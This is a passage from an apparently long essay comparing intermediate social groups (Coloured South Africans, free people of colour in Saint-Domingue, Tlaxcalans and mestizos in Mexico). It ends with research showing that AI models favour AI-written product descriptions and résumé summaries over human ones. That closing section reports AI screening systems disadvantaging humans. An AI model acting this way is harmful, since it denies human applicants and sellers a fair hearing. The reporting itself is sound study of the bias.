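Coloured voters have since moved away from the National Party, which dissolved in 2005, and many turned to the DA. Newer parties now compete for them, including the Patriotic Alliance, whose main support is in Coloured communities. In June 2026 it increased its majority over the DA in a Malmesbury ward, in what was once the DA's safest municipality (Sussman 2026, *Patriotic Alliance notches easy win to retain key Malmesbury ward*). Before the local elections of 4 November, the DA's leader warned that small parties could deprive it of its majority in Cape Town. *Hill-Lewis warns small parties could cost DA its Cape Town majority* (Cruywagen 2026) noted that several of these parties were appealing to Coloured voters.

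The DA held Cape Town with an expected 58% of the vote (allAfrica, *DA Gains Black Voters, Declares Cape Town Win*, 2026). Elsewhere in the province, no party won a majority in 16 of 25 councils, so small parties could help choose mayors (Ncube, *Western Cape Councils Race to Pick Mayors*, 2026). In Laingsburg, the Patriotic Alliance agreed to work with ActionSA, another opposition party, which took control of the council. South African ballots do not record race, so the results cannot show exactly how Coloured people voted, but they do show that parties now have to bargain for support in places where the National Party once removed Coloured voters from the common roll.

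## Free people of colour in Saint-Domingue

The free people of colour in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti in 1804, owned plantations and slaves, and their men filled most of the colony's militia. They could bargain with military force, whereas Coloured South Africans could bargain with votes when their governments allowed them to vote. In the 15 years after 1789, the free people of colour allied at different times with white planters, the French government and armies of former slaves, and some of them went on to govern Haiti.

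### A free class that owned slaves

The group included everyone who was free and had known African ancestry, from former slaves to families who had been free for generations. Some members were black and others of mixed descent, though the richest were mostly mixed. In a passage translated in CHNM's *Saint Domingue*, the colonial lawyer Moreau de Saint-Méry called freedmen a class "situated between the master and the slave". That describes their rank better than their property, since many owned slaves.

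Estimates of their number differ, as Stein shows in *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792*.

| Estimate for about 1789 | Whites | Free people of colour | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official census | 30,831 | 24,848 | 434,429 |
| Moreau's overall totals | 40,000 | 27,500 | 452,000–462,000 |
| Sum of Moreau's parish figures | 33,653 | 23,424 | 425,146 |
| Jacques Houdaille, 1973 | 28,000 | 30,000 | not given |

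Stein thinks most writers of the time exaggerated the number of whites and undercounted everyone else. According to the census figures, free people of colour were only about 5% of the population but 45% of the free population.

Their wealth is harder to establish. Julien Raimond, an indigo planter who became their spokesman in Paris, wrote in 1792 that they owned more than half the land and a third of the slaves. He was arguing that people with so much at stake deserved equal rights, and Stein considers his figures exaggerated. The historian Adolphe Cabon put their share of the land at about a fifth. *French Rule*, from The Haitian Revolution, gives the commonly repeated figure of a third of plantation property and a quarter of the slaves. Most of the group had no plantation. King's *The Gens de Couleur* describes the majority as artisans, labourers and small farmers, who grew much of the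 food eaten in the towns and on the big estates.

### Armed but not equal

France's slave code of 1685 gave freed people nearly the same rights as people born free, and until the 1760s some rich families of mixed descent belonged to the colonial elite. In *Before Haiti*, Garrigus (2006) uses a notary's paper to show how this changed. The notary drew it up for Raimond, then 22, on 15 May 1766 and called him "Sieur", a title for respectable citizens. He then saw his error and wrote *quarteron* in the margin, meaning that one of Raimond's four grandparents was African.

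New rules barred free people of colour from entering France without permission and from holding even small meetings. Other laws, according to Fischer's *The Push for Equality*, restricted the work they could do and their use of honorific titles and French family names, though officials may not have enforced all of them. Their freedom could also be insecure. In 1767 Paul Carenan bought an indigo estate with 60 slaves for 130,000 livres. Three years later a court ruled that he was a slave because nobody had registered his manumission papers.

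Stein blames the new rules on the *petits blancs*, poor whites who arrived in large numbers after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. They competed with free people of colour for work and resented those who had grown rich. Garrigus puts more weight on leading white colonists, who wanted France to end military rule. Stressing a common whiteness let them present themselves as fully French and gave poor whites a rank above rich planters of colour. He points out that Jamaica had a similar plantation economy, yet its assembly granted civil rights to more than 200 free people of colour. Raimond knew that Brazil, where Degler later found his escape hatch, was also more flexible, and he urged French officials to copy it. The two explanations are compatible, because Garrigus agrees that white resentment helped the rules spread.

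The colony continued to arm free men of colour while humiliating them. King estimates that soldiers of colour made up about two-thirds of militia units and all of the *maréchaussée*, the rural police who hunted runaway slaves. Garrigus's *'Buccaneers Became Ballet Masters'* (2008) makes the more cautious claim that most of the police rank and file were men of colour. It also describes Governor d'Estaing's attempt in the mid-1760s to turn this police force into a permanent legion, in which free men of colour would have to serve but only whites could be officers. He had to imprison men in the North who refused to serve.

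White planters hated compulsory militia service too. In 1769 some of them raised armed bands against it in the West and South, and recruited free men of colour by warning of a "new slavery". The governor put down the revolt. Ten years later more than 500 men of colour sailed to Georgia to fight for France in the American Revolution. Several of them became commanders in the 1790s.

### Ogé and the decree of May 1791

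In August 1789 France's revolutionary assembly declared that men are born free and equal in rights. Raimond and other free men of colour in Paris asked it to apply this principle to them. They wanted rank to depend on wealth instead of colour. They presented themselves as the only colonists truly loyal to France, and offered to help white planters preserve slavery in return for equality.

The planters' lobby refused. In March 1790 the Assembly let the colonists run their internal affairs, but the wording was vague enough for whites to keep everyone else out of politics. In the parish of Petite-Rivière, whites had already tried to make free men of colour swear to respect white people and to shed their last drop of blood for them.

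Vincent Ogé, a coffee merchant who had come to Paris on business, gave up on petitions. *Vincent Ogé Jeune (1757-91)* (Garrigus, 2011) ranks him among the wealthiest free men of colour in Saint-Domingue. He returned there in October 1790 and raised a small force of militiamen in Grande-Rivière, one of only two northern parishes where free people of colour outnumbered whites. They demanded the vote and tried to march on Cap Français, the main port. Ogé's men won one quick victory before the whites routed them. He fled to the Spanish part of the island, but the authorities there sent him back. In early 1791 executioners broke Ogé and three companions on the wheel and mounted their heads on posts.

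Free men of colour in the West and South did not join Ogé's revolt, and he neither called on slaves to rise nor asked for abolition. Stein notes that both Ogé and the whites who killed him claimed to be preventing a slave revolt.

Vincent Ogé's death won free people of colour support in Paris. On 15 May 1791 the Assembly gave political rights to free men of colour whose parents had both been free. The great majority did not qualify, so the decree let French liberals honour their principles while changing little for the planters. The colonists still refused to accept it, and Governor Blanchelande sided with them. On 24 September the Assembly, not yet aware that the colony's slaves had risen, suspended the decree to win back the whites.

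### The slave uprising and the price of equality

On the night of 22–23 August, slaves on the northern sugar plain began to burn their masters' estates. Observers soon reported more than 200 sugar plantations and 1,000 coffee plantations ruined. Whites now badly needed the free men of colour, who had experience of fighting runaways and could make the revolt worse if they joined it. The free men of colour got different terms in return, depending on where they lived.

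Free people of colour made up about 35% of the free population on the northern plain, and they had just seen Ogé's revolt fail. Many also feared losing their own privileges if the slaves won. They did much of the fighting against the rebels but gained no concessions from the whites.

In the West, free people of colour were nearly half the free population and faced no general slave revolt. Near Port-au-Prince, men of colour defeated the petits blancs on 2 September. Rich whites then took control of the city and signed an agreement to honour the May decree. Petits blancs regained power in October and repudiated the agreement. When the rich whites returned, representatives of 14 parishes signed a second treaty promising full equality. Petits blancs seized the city again on 21 November. Fighting broke out, much of Port-au-Prince burned, and whites massacred people of colour who could not escape,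 most of them women and children.

The rich whites had gained from these agreements because an alliance protected their plantations. The petits blancs broke the agreements because they had little property to protect and because equality would place many men of colour above them.

Free men of colour also abandoned the 200 to 300 slaves, nicknamed "the Swiss", whom they had recruited as allies for the fighting around Port-au-Prince. As part of the settlement with the whites, their leaders agreed to deport the Swiss, and whites later killed dozens of them.

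By early 1792 similar agreements covered most of the West. In outlying parts of the North, free men of colour won concessions by threatening to start slave revolts. At Fort-Dauphin, where the whites signed nothing, the free men of colour burned the plantations. Most of these men used the slaves as a threat while trying to join the dominant side, which makes sense for people who owned slaves. Stonequist would have expected rejected people to lead the subordinate side.

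Free men of colour won equality in regions where they could fight against the whites, but men of the same legal rank gained nothing where they fought for the whites without conditions. This is good evidence that being armed helped the group most when it could fight for either side. But the groups that did better were also larger and further from the uprising, so we can't say how much each advantage mattered.

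Brown University's *The Civil Commissions, the Free People of Color, and Abolition (1791-1793)* describes how the deputy Marguerite-Élie Guadet argued in Paris that whites needed equality for free people of colour to defeat the slaves. The Assemblée Nationale's *Loi relative aux Colonies, & aux moyens d'y appaiser les troubles* of 4 April 1792 followed this reasoning, claiming in its preamble that only the united efforts of citizens could save their property from pillage and fire. The law gave free men of colour and free black men the same political rights as white colonists, whether or not their parents had been free. They could vote in parish assemblies and hold any office if they met the conditions set in 1790. In July, an alliance of rich whites and men of colour finally took Port-au-Prince.

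France had granted men of colour political equality to protect slavery. The bargain gave it an army, but it undercut that purpose within 17 months. Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, one of three commissioners whom Paris sent to enforce the law, worked with men of colour against hostile whites. By August 1793 France was at war with Spain and Britain, and he needed more soldiers than the men of colour could supply, so on 29 August he freed the slaves of the North. Men of colour kept their political equality, but France now had a much larger ally in the former slaves. Some planters of colour went over to the British, who kept slavery in the areas they occupied. Others stayed with the republic and commanded former slaves.

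### Rigaud against Louverture

The republic's two strongest generals in the colony were André Rigaud and Toussaint Louverture. Rigaud, the son of a French planter and an enslaved woman, had trained as a goldsmith in Bordeaux and fought in Georgia. BlackPast's *André Rigaud (1761-1811)* notes that he was in effect ruler of the South by 1796. Louverture, a black former slave, had joined the French in 1794 and controlled most of the North.

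France gained from both Louverture and Rigaud while they fought the British, but some French officials feared Louverture's growing power. After the British agreed to leave in 1798, Louverture forced out the French agent, Gabriel Hédouville. As Hédouville left, he released Rigaud from Louverture's authority. Rigaud's troops attacked in June 1799. The United States, then in an undeclared naval war with France, helped Louverture. His forces had won by August 1800, and Rigaud went into exile. Louverture's general Jean-Jacques Dessalines carried out reprisals in the South, and the number of deaths is still disputed.

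Many accounts explain the war in terms of colour. Macmillan's textbook account, *The War of Haitian Independence*, says that the free elite of colour resented the rise of former slaves such as Louverture. Louverture in turn accused the elite of sharing white settlers' prejudices. Daut's *Napoleon's Man in Haiti* (2024) says that Rigaud rejected the accusation and stressed his commitment to the republic and abolition. His denial proves little, since either general would have lost support by admitting to prejudice.

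The two armies divided only loosely along colour lines. Men of mixed descent dominated Rigaud's officer corps, but most of his soldiers and some of his officers were black. Augustin Clervaux, a general of mixed descent, served Louverture. Louis-Jacques Bauvais, who had led the men of colour near Port-au-Prince in 1791, refused to take part and left the colony.

The two sides did not divide neatly by property either. Rigaud's supporters included landowners who had been free before the revolution, while Louverture's soldiers were mostly former slaves. But Louverture was free by 1776, so he was legally one of the free people of colour. He also encouraged white planters to return, and both generals made former slaves keep working on plantations.

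Region explains more of the war between Rigaud and Louverture than colour does. Mapping the Haitian Revolution's *Revolt against Louverture* describes a semi-autonomous South facing Louverture, who held the North and West, and Hazareesingh (2022) presents Louverture's victory as part of his effort to control the whole island. The New York Review of Books points out that Rigaud also opposed Louverture's attempts to gain more autonomy from France. The strongest evidence is from 1810, when Rigaud returned from exile and set up a separate southern government against Alexandre Pétion, a man of mixed descent who had fought under him in the war.

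Garrigus connects region and colour. Army service and the constant arrival of African captives helped create a distinct class of free black soldiers around Cap Français. The South imported fewer slaves, traded illegally with other Caribbean islands and produced no such class, so its leaders came mainly from old families of mixed descent. On this account, the war was a struggle for power between two regional governments whose histories had given them leaders of different colours. This explanation fits the evidence better than one of a war between black and mixed-race people, but once the fighting began, accusations of prejudice gave each side another reason to distrust the other.

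The oldest histories are partisan. Saint-Louis recounts in *A Guerra do Sul e as Apostas do Comércio Internacional* that Thomas Madiou justified Louverture and thought his victory made independence easier, while Beaubrun Ardouin claimed that white colonists had paid Louverture and that he served British interests. Ardouin came from the South and belonged to the mixed-race elite that governed Haiti when he wrote in the 1840s.

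### Changing sides again

In 1802, Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army under General Charles Leclerc to retake the colony. Rigaud and Pétion returned with it. Pétion fought for the French against Louverture's forces, so France once more gained experienced officers from the free people of colour. Leclerc deported Rigaud within months and later seized Louverture.

News then came that the French commander in Guadeloupe had reserved citizenship for whites and was restoring slavery, which showed what a French victory would mean. In October 1802 Pétion and Clervaux changed sides, and Dessalines followed within days. Pétion accepted Dessalines as commander, although Dessalines had helped defeat him two years earlier. Leclerc's successor, Donatien de Rochambeau, had many men of colour killed, including some who had stayed loyal, and drove much of the South into the revolt. The French surrendered in November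 1803.

Neither former slaves nor free men of colour could easily have won independence alone. Former slaves supplied most of the soldiers, while free men of colour brought military experience, education and local followings, especially in the South. Louis Boisrond-Tonnerre, who came from a southern family of colour, wrote the declaration of independence.

Dessalines then ordered the killing of most of the remaining French whites. The CARICOM Reparations Commission's *The End of the Plantocracy* notes that the constitution of 1805 declared all Haitians black whatever their complexion. Haiti therefore no longer had an intermediate group in law. Mexico also abolished caste terms after independence, but without giving everyone the name of the lower group.

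### Land and power in Haiti

Disputes over land soon divided the former allies. Many people of mixed descent had taken over estates that had belonged to white relatives, and Dessalines ordered officials to check their titles to the land. Southern officers rebelled, and soldiers killed him in October 1806. Many people besides landowners resented his rule, but the threat to property gave the southern elite a strong reason to act.

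Haiti then split between Henri Christophe, a black general who ruled the North, and Pétion, who governed the West and South from 1807. Pétion gave large estates to senior officers and small plots to ordinary soldiers. This won him support among black veterans without taking land from the elite. Jean-Pierre Boyer, who succeeded him in 1818, had also fought for Rigaud. Boyer gained the North after Christophe killed himself in 1820, and ruled the country until 1843.

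Boyer's government served landowners and officials more than the rural majority. In 1825, in return for recognition, he agreed to pay France 150 million francs, largely to compensate former colonists. A law of 1826 was meant to bind farm workers to estates, but many peasants had their own plots and ignored it. Garrigus writes that descendants of men like Raimond ruled Haiti for much of the nineteenth century. Ardouin helped to justify this in his histories, where he credited free men of color with starting the revolution and described their descendants as the nation's natural leaders.

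Anglo-Indians also had military training, but they served under British command and mostly depended on government wages. Haiti's elite of colour had its own officers, and its income came from its land rather than from an employer who might leave. These advantages let its members switch allies several times and still have something to offer each new one.

The mixed-race elite could not overcome the black majority's advantage in numbers. After rebels overthrew Boyer, the elite often tried to govern through elderly black presidents. In 1847 it helped choose Faustin Soulouque, a black general whom many politicians expected to control. Soulouque built his own following, and in April 1848 his troops killed many members of the elite in Port-au-Prince.

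## People of mixed descent and indigenous allies in Mexico

Haiti legally abolished its intermediate group by calling every citizen black. Mexico came closer to what advocates of merging with AI hope for. Most Mexicans eventually came to think of themselves as mestizos, people of mixed Spanish and indigenous descent, so descendants of the conquerors and the conquered shared one name. This took about four centuries, during which two different groups held intermediate positions. Indigenous allies of the Spanish had privileges from the start, while most people of mixed descent had to work their way up.

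### What the Tlaxcalans got for their help

Tlaxcala was an independent state east of the Aztec capital. Its armies fought Cortés when he arrived in 1519 and then joined him. After the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital in 1520, the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala to recover. According to the Tlaxcalans, Cortés promised them there that, in return for men, weapons and food, they would receive the city of Cholula, a share of whatever they conquered together, command of a fortress in Mexico City, and permanent freedom from tribute.

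*Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala* (Guzmán Ortiz 2021) traces the petitions in which Tlaxcala's council tried to have this promise honored. The first to mention it dates from 1562, more than 40 years after the event. In 1565 the council drew up 24 questions about its services to the Crown, including one about the promise, and put them to 17 Spanish veterans. A royal decree of 1575 repeated the promise as fact. Kokotajlo's statement that the Spanish broke signed treaties with their allies is therefore too strong for Tlaxcala, whose claim rested on a remembered promise, though the king accepted it.

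The Crown treated Tlaxcala differently from other provinces. Cortés told the emperor in 1524 that he had shared out other peoples among his men but not the Tlaxcalans. In 1535 the emperor ruled that nobody could receive the province as an *encomienda*, a grant of indigenous tribute and labour to a Spaniard. In 1545 the Crown recognised a council of Tlaxcalan nobles, which governed the province and collected its taxes. The Crown later granted coats of arms and grander titles.

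In practice, Tlaxcala did not gain freedom from tribute. It owed 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year, several hundred tonnes. In 1585 the king permanently exempted its people from all tribute, but officials had renamed the payment a "recognition" ten years earlier, and they went on collecting it. In 1590 the king promised not to raise it for 30 years, but three years later the viceroy, who governed the colony for him, added a new tax.

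Officials calculated the new tax for 16,000 taxpayers, although epidemics had left far fewer. The council, which had reason to count low, said in 1624 that the province's population had fallen from 300,000 at the conquest to no more than 7,000. An official count finished in 1628 found 12,060 taxpayers, a quarter fewer than the treasury had used for the tax, even though the treasury had reason to count high. Between 1597 and 1608 the authorities jailed 27 Tlaxcalan nobles and seized officials' property to cover the province's debts.

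Tax collection also made the nobles a buffer, because commoners paid their own council and blamed it when the burden grew. In 1670 the viceroy's officials told commoners that a new count would cut each person's payment from five pesos to two. Many welcomed the count as a defeat for their nobles and only later found that they owed more. In 1680, during a protest against a tax on *pulque*, a fermented drink, someone split the indigenous governor's head open.

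Even so, the privileges lasted longer than most colonial bargains. The Crown's law code of 1681 included seven of them, such as the right to write to the king without going through the viceroy. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of royal concessions to the Tlaxcalans dated 1732 to 1808, almost the end of Spanish rule. The Crown kept its promises about land and self-government fairly well, but it hardly kept those about money.

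These privileges gave the Tlaxcalans a reason to defend the ranking that set them apart. In 1591 some 400 families moved north to settle land that nomadic peoples were defending against the Spanish. Martinez (2004), in *"Noble" Tlaxcalans*, studied one of their towns, San Esteban, next to Saltillo. The king had given the settlers noble status for their help, and two centuries later their descendants were still going to court over it. She argues that the descendants challenged particular colonial policies but supported the racial hierarchy, because their claim depended on it. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* describes a similar case in Tlaxcala itself, where Don José Salazar, an indigenous nobleman, qualified as a master goldworker but first had to swear never to take a non-Spanish apprentice.

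The council also tried to keep out people of mixed descent, a rival intermediate group that competed for the same posts. Spaniards were marrying Tlaxcalan noblewomen for their land and influence, and in 1585 the council won a ruling that only indigenous nobles could be governor. The viceroys ignored the ruling when it suited them, and in 1663 imposed a mestizo governor, Nicolás Méndez de Luna.

### Castes on paper and in daily life

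New Spain, the colony that became Mexico, had one set of rules for Spaniards and another for Indians. Indians paid tribute, ran their own town councils and had a special court. Officials called people of mixed descent *castas*. A mestizo had Spanish and indigenous parents, and a mulatto had Spanish and African ones. Mestizos did not owe tribute, but free mulattoes did, and rules restricted both groups' access to the priesthood, the universities and some guilds.

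Eighteenth-century painters made the caste system look far more exact than it was. They painted sets of family portraits that labeled the child of every combination of parents, with terms such as *lobo* (wolf) or *tente en el aire* (hold yourself in mid-air). Officials normally used only a few terms, and used them loosely. In one bigamy case in Mexico City, the same woman was recorded as *china*, *loba* and *parda*.

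In the first generation a father's recognition could settle a child's rank. Cortés had a son, Martín, with his indigenous interpreter Malintzin, and got the pope to declare the boy legitimate. Later families had several other ways to move:

- Marriage could change the next generation's category. By a common rule the child of a Spaniard and a mestizo was a *castizo*, and the child of a castizo and a Spaniard was a Spaniard again. People with African ancestors had no equally accepted way back.
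- Priests wrote down a category at baptisms, marriages and burials. They usually went by looks, reputation or the family's own word, so money and Spanish friends helped.
- An indigenous villager who moved to a city, spoke Spanish and changed his clothes might pass as a mestizo and stop paying tribute.
- From 1795 the Crown had a price list for dispensations. Release from the status of *pardo*, a person of part-African descent, cost 500 reales, about 250 days' pay for a labourer earning two reales a day. Few people bought one, and most of the buyers lived around the Caribbean.

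Historians have long disputed how much the caste categories still mattered by the end of the colonial period. Chance and Taylor (1977) opened the dispute with *Estate and Class in a Colonial City*, a study of Oaxaca based on a 1792 census. They argued that economic class was displacing the old legal ranks, since creoles (Spaniards born in the Americas) worked at every level and many marriages crossed caste lines. Robert McCaa, Stuart Schwartz and Arturo Grubessich replied that the same figures showed creoles holding far more than their share of elite and skilled jobs, with mestizos and mulattoes concentrated in lower-ranking ones. Celia Wu found much the same in Querétaro.

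Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a town has 400 creole men, 600 men of mixed descent and 100 top jobs, of which creoles hold 90. Most creoles (310 of the 400) do ordinary work, so being creole is a poor guide to a man's job. But a creole's chance of a top job is 22.5%, against 1.7% for a man of mixed descent.

The critics' reading seems better supported as a description of who held which jobs than as evidence about descent, because success could change a person's recorded caste. If the census listed a prosperous mestizo as a Spaniard, it would overstate the link between Spanish descent and prosperity. Some of the link between caste and occupation therefore existed because occupation affected recorded caste.

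### One name for everyone

The official Fernando Navarro y Noriega estimated that Mexico had about 6.1 million people in 1810, the year the war of independence began. He classed 60% of them as Indians, 22% as castas (people of mixed descent) and 18% as Spaniards, nearly all born in Mexico.

The war of independence gave both sides reasons to drop the legal castes. Miguel Hidalgo, the priest who started the revolt, needed indigenous and mixed-descent soldiers, and he declared an end to slavery and tribute. José María Morelos, who later led the rebels, ordered that everyone except Europeans be called Americans. In 1821 the royalist officer Agustín de Iturbide changed sides with a plan that opened public posts to all inhabitants, and the following year the new congress told officials and priests to stop recording people's origins. An alliance that needed soldiers from every caste had ended the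 legal categories long before mixed people were a majority.

Equality before the law removed protections as well as burdens. Indigenous towns lost their separate legal standing, and an 1856 law broke up land that communities held in common. San Esteban, whose people had defended their status for more than 200 years, became part of Saltillo in 1834. Tlaxcala, however, stayed separate from its larger neighbour Puebla and became a state in 1857, which it remains today. In Yucatán, many Maya rebelled in 1847 in what people called the Caste War, although Mexico had abolished castes a generation earlier. The war went on for decades.

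Mixed descent became an official ideal only after the revolution that began in 1910. In 1916 the anthropologist Manuel Gamio called for Mexico's peoples to fuse into one nation with one language. José Vasconcelos, who ran the education ministry from 1921 to 1924, sent teachers into the countryside and paid painters to cover public buildings with murals of Mexican history. In *La raza cósmica* (1925) he predicted that Latin America would produce a "cosmic race" that combined all the others.

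Vasconcelos's view of racial mixture was generous compared with the theories then popular in Europe and the United States, which treated mixture as decay. But he did not expect every race to contribute equally. He thought that Indians could enter the future only through modern Latin culture, and that types he considered ugly would gradually die out by choice. The schools he founded taught in Spanish. Indigenous people could join the nation on the same terms as everyone else only if they stopped living as indigenous people.

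The 1921 census classed 59% of Mexicans as mixed, 29% as indigenous and 10% as white. Later censuses dropped the question about race and asked about language instead, which for several decades made it hard to check whether skin colour still affected people's lives.

### What surveys of skin colour find

Researchers began to fill this gap in the 2010s with surveys that record skin tone as well as income or possessions. *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (2022) compares 25 Latin American countries and calls the idea of a cosmic race both a fact and a myth. Mixture was the norm in the region, but it did not end racial inequality.

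*Unequal gradients* (Monroy-Gómez-Franco, Vélez-Grajales and Yalonetzky, 2026) is the largest of the recent Mexican studies. It combines surveys from 2016 and 2017 covering 37,259 adults aged 25 to 64, who matched their own skin to a card with 11 tones. About 12% chose a light tone, 80% an intermediate one and 7% a dark one. Respondents also listed the goods and services in their current home and in their home at age 14, which the economists used to rank both households.

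Among people who grew up poor, those with intermediate skin did almost as well as those with light skin. Men with intermediate skin who grew up in the poorest fifth were about as likely to stay there as light-skinned men, while for women the gap was 5 percentage points. Dark-skinned people were at a clearer disadvantage. After the economists allowed for parents' schooling, home state and indigenous parentage, dark-skinned men who started at the very bottom ended up about 6.5 places lower on a scale of 100 than light-skinned men who started there, and dark-skinned women about 4 places lower than light-skinned women.

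Skin colour matters more at the top, where a light-skinned minority still keeps its position better than the mixed majority two centuries after independence. Light-skinned men from the richest fifth were 9 percentage points more likely to stay there than men with intermediate skin tones. For women the same gap was 18 points, and between light-skinned and dark-skinned women it was 30. Monroy-Gómez-Franco and colleagues connect this with ethnographic studies in which members of the elite treat light skin as a sign that someone belongs.

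People who see themselves as successful may also see themselves as lighter, just as a rich mestizo could be recorded as a Spaniard in a parish register. *Características étnico-raciales y desigualdad de oportunidades en México* (Krozer and Estrada Aguilar, 2025) avoids relying on self-reported skin tone by using a 2023 survey of 17,843 people in which interviewers measured the skin of the hand with an optical device. It divides the sample into thirds by tone and compares those who grew up in the poorest fifth of the country.

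| Skin tone | Still in the poorest fifth, all Mexico | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest third | 61.5% | 40.8% | 71.5% |
| Middle third | 52.8% | 23.1% | 65.3% |
| Lightest third | 40.5% | 23.3% | 52.4% |

The gap of 21 points between the darkest and lightest thirds can't be due to how people describe themselves. But a light-skinned southerner was more likely to stay poor than a dark-skinned northerner, so part of the national gap comes from where people live. Monroy-Gómez-Franco and Vélez-Grajales (2020) had already warned that national figures exaggerate the effect of colour for this reason. Unexpectedly, a slightly larger share of dark-skinned than light-skinned people rose from the poorest fifth to the richest (3.1% against 1.8%), but so few people did so that the difference may be due to chance.

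Family wealth matters much more than skin tone in the same survey. *La persistencia de la desigualdad de oportunidades* (2025), by the Mexican social mobility research centre CEEY, attributes at least 48% of economic inequality to circumstances people did not choose. The resources of the childhood home account for 54% of that part, while skin tone and being indigenous account for 2% each. The 2% shares include only what each factor adds once parents' wealth is known, so if discrimination kept someone's grandparents poor, the effect is counted as family wealth.

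These surveys can't prove that colour itself causes the gaps, but an experiment by Eva Arceo-Gómez and Raymundo Campos-Vázquez comes closer. They sent employers in Mexico City about 8,000 invented CVs with photographs. Women who looked indigenous got fewer replies than equally qualified women who looked white, but there was no such difference among men. This result fits the larger gaps among women at the top of the scale, though the experiment measured replies rather than job offers.

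### Those who stayed indigenous

In the survey that Krozer and Estrada Aguilar used, indigenous people who had grown up in the poorest fifth were more likely to still be there than mestizo or white people. The share was 64.6% for people who called themselves indigenous and 69.9% for speakers of an indigenous language, compared with 48.4% for those who called themselves mestizo and 50.9% for those who called themselves white. The old boundary between Spaniards and mestizos does not appear in these figures. The share was highest, at 79.9%, among the few respondents who called themselves black.

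Solís and Güémez (2021) used the 2016 survey to compare language, skin tone and how people identify themselves. All three were linked to economic position, language most strongly. This is partly because many speakers of indigenous languages live in poor rural areas in the south. It may also reflect the old policy, since schools and offices that work only in Spanish disadvantage people who keep another language.

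A person could avoid that disadvantage by giving up the language, and millions of families did. Roughly 6% of Mexicans now speak an indigenous language. But some people who lost the language kept the identity. *Social Stratification in Mexico* notes that close to 15% of Mexicans identified as indigenous in the 2010 census, and that 58% of them spoke only Spanish. The state has also partly changed course. In 1992 it amended the constitution to describe the nation as multicultural, and in 2001, after an indigenous uprising in Chiapas, it added a right to indigenous self-determination within the nation.

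The mixed share of Mexico's population rose from 22% to 59% between 1810 and 1921, while the indigenous share fell by half. Intermarriage alone does not seem to explain this growth. The two counts used different definitions, but much of the shift probably came from families who changed category by changing their language, clothes or address. Coloured South Africans could never increase their numbers this way because the state fixed the boundary on both sides, and they remained a small minority.

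Mexico's mestizos could define the nation because they were the majority, and no later government could treat them as a buffer between two other peoples. Their majority status did much less for indigenous people, who ranked below them. An indigenous family could join the majority at almost any time, but only by giving up what made it indigenous. Those who refused were still excluded, now by mestizos.

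## How people and AI systems treat AI-assisted humans today

An indigenous family in colonial Mexico could sometimes escape tribute by changing its language and clothes. A job applicant today can gain a smaller advantage by having AI rewrite a résumé, because AI screening systems often rate AI-written text higher. But people tend to think less of someone when they learn that person used AI. This treatment gives some early evidence on whether human-AI hybrid groups will erase the line between humans and AI or become a buffer that both sides attack. The evidence mostly concerns mild forms of AI use, such as help with writing.

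### Models choosing between human and AI descriptions

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B). The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, without being told who had written which description.

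The researchers tried to give the human and AI descriptions the same content. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the model that wrote the new description worked from that list. For papers, the model received everything except the abstract, with instructions to write a new one of roughly the same length. The film summaries were less closely matched because the model received only a title and a year.

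A model might choose AI-written text because the text is better, so Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. They counted only the difference between the models' choices and the research assistants' as bias.

| Item | Model that wrote the AI text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
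| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Only six people judged each kind of item, and they were not real customers. The 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions is probably too large for a few unusual judges to explain, but the gaps for papers and films could shrink or disappear with a bigger sample.

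Some models' tendency to pick whichever description came first may also have hidden part of the bias. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to correct for this, which is fair to both texts but pushes the result towards 50%. For example, a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining trials, will choose the AI text in only 58% of all trials.

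Laurito and colleagues predict that such a bias would create a "gate tax". If employers, shops and journals use AI to sort what people send them, anyone who wants a fair hearing would have to pay for a good AI writing assistant. People who cannot or will not pay would lose opportunities, and those who do pay would be spending money only to avoid discrimination. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents that do business independently come to trade mainly with each other and gradually leave humans out.

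In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the original data to check whether the five models, which both wrote and judged the texts, favoured their own writing. After he adjusted for some models writing more appealing text and some choosing AI text more readily, models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

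An applicant would not need to guess which model an employer uses, because text from one good model should also do well with the others. Żatuchin re-analysed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models favoured their own text by about 15 points. But each model's own text also repeated that model's existing position, so agreement may explain the preference.

### Résumés and cover letters

A gate tax would matter most to ordinary people when they apply for jobs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each AI model tested wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the human one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose its own almost 99% of the time.

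Xu and colleagues then adjusted for the length, tone and vocabulary of each summary and for how well it matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models still favored their own summary over the human one by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap was 82 points, which corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Three small models showed much weaker preferences or none.

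Statistical adjustment can miss aspects of good writing, so the researchers also paid 18 people to compare summaries. The three models checked this way still chose their own summaries in pairs where people preferred the human one. When the models polished human summaries instead of writing new ones, GPT-4o's adjusted gap fell but was still large, at 49 points. Preferences between models were weaker and inconsistent. For example, GPT-4o preferred summaries by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to its own.

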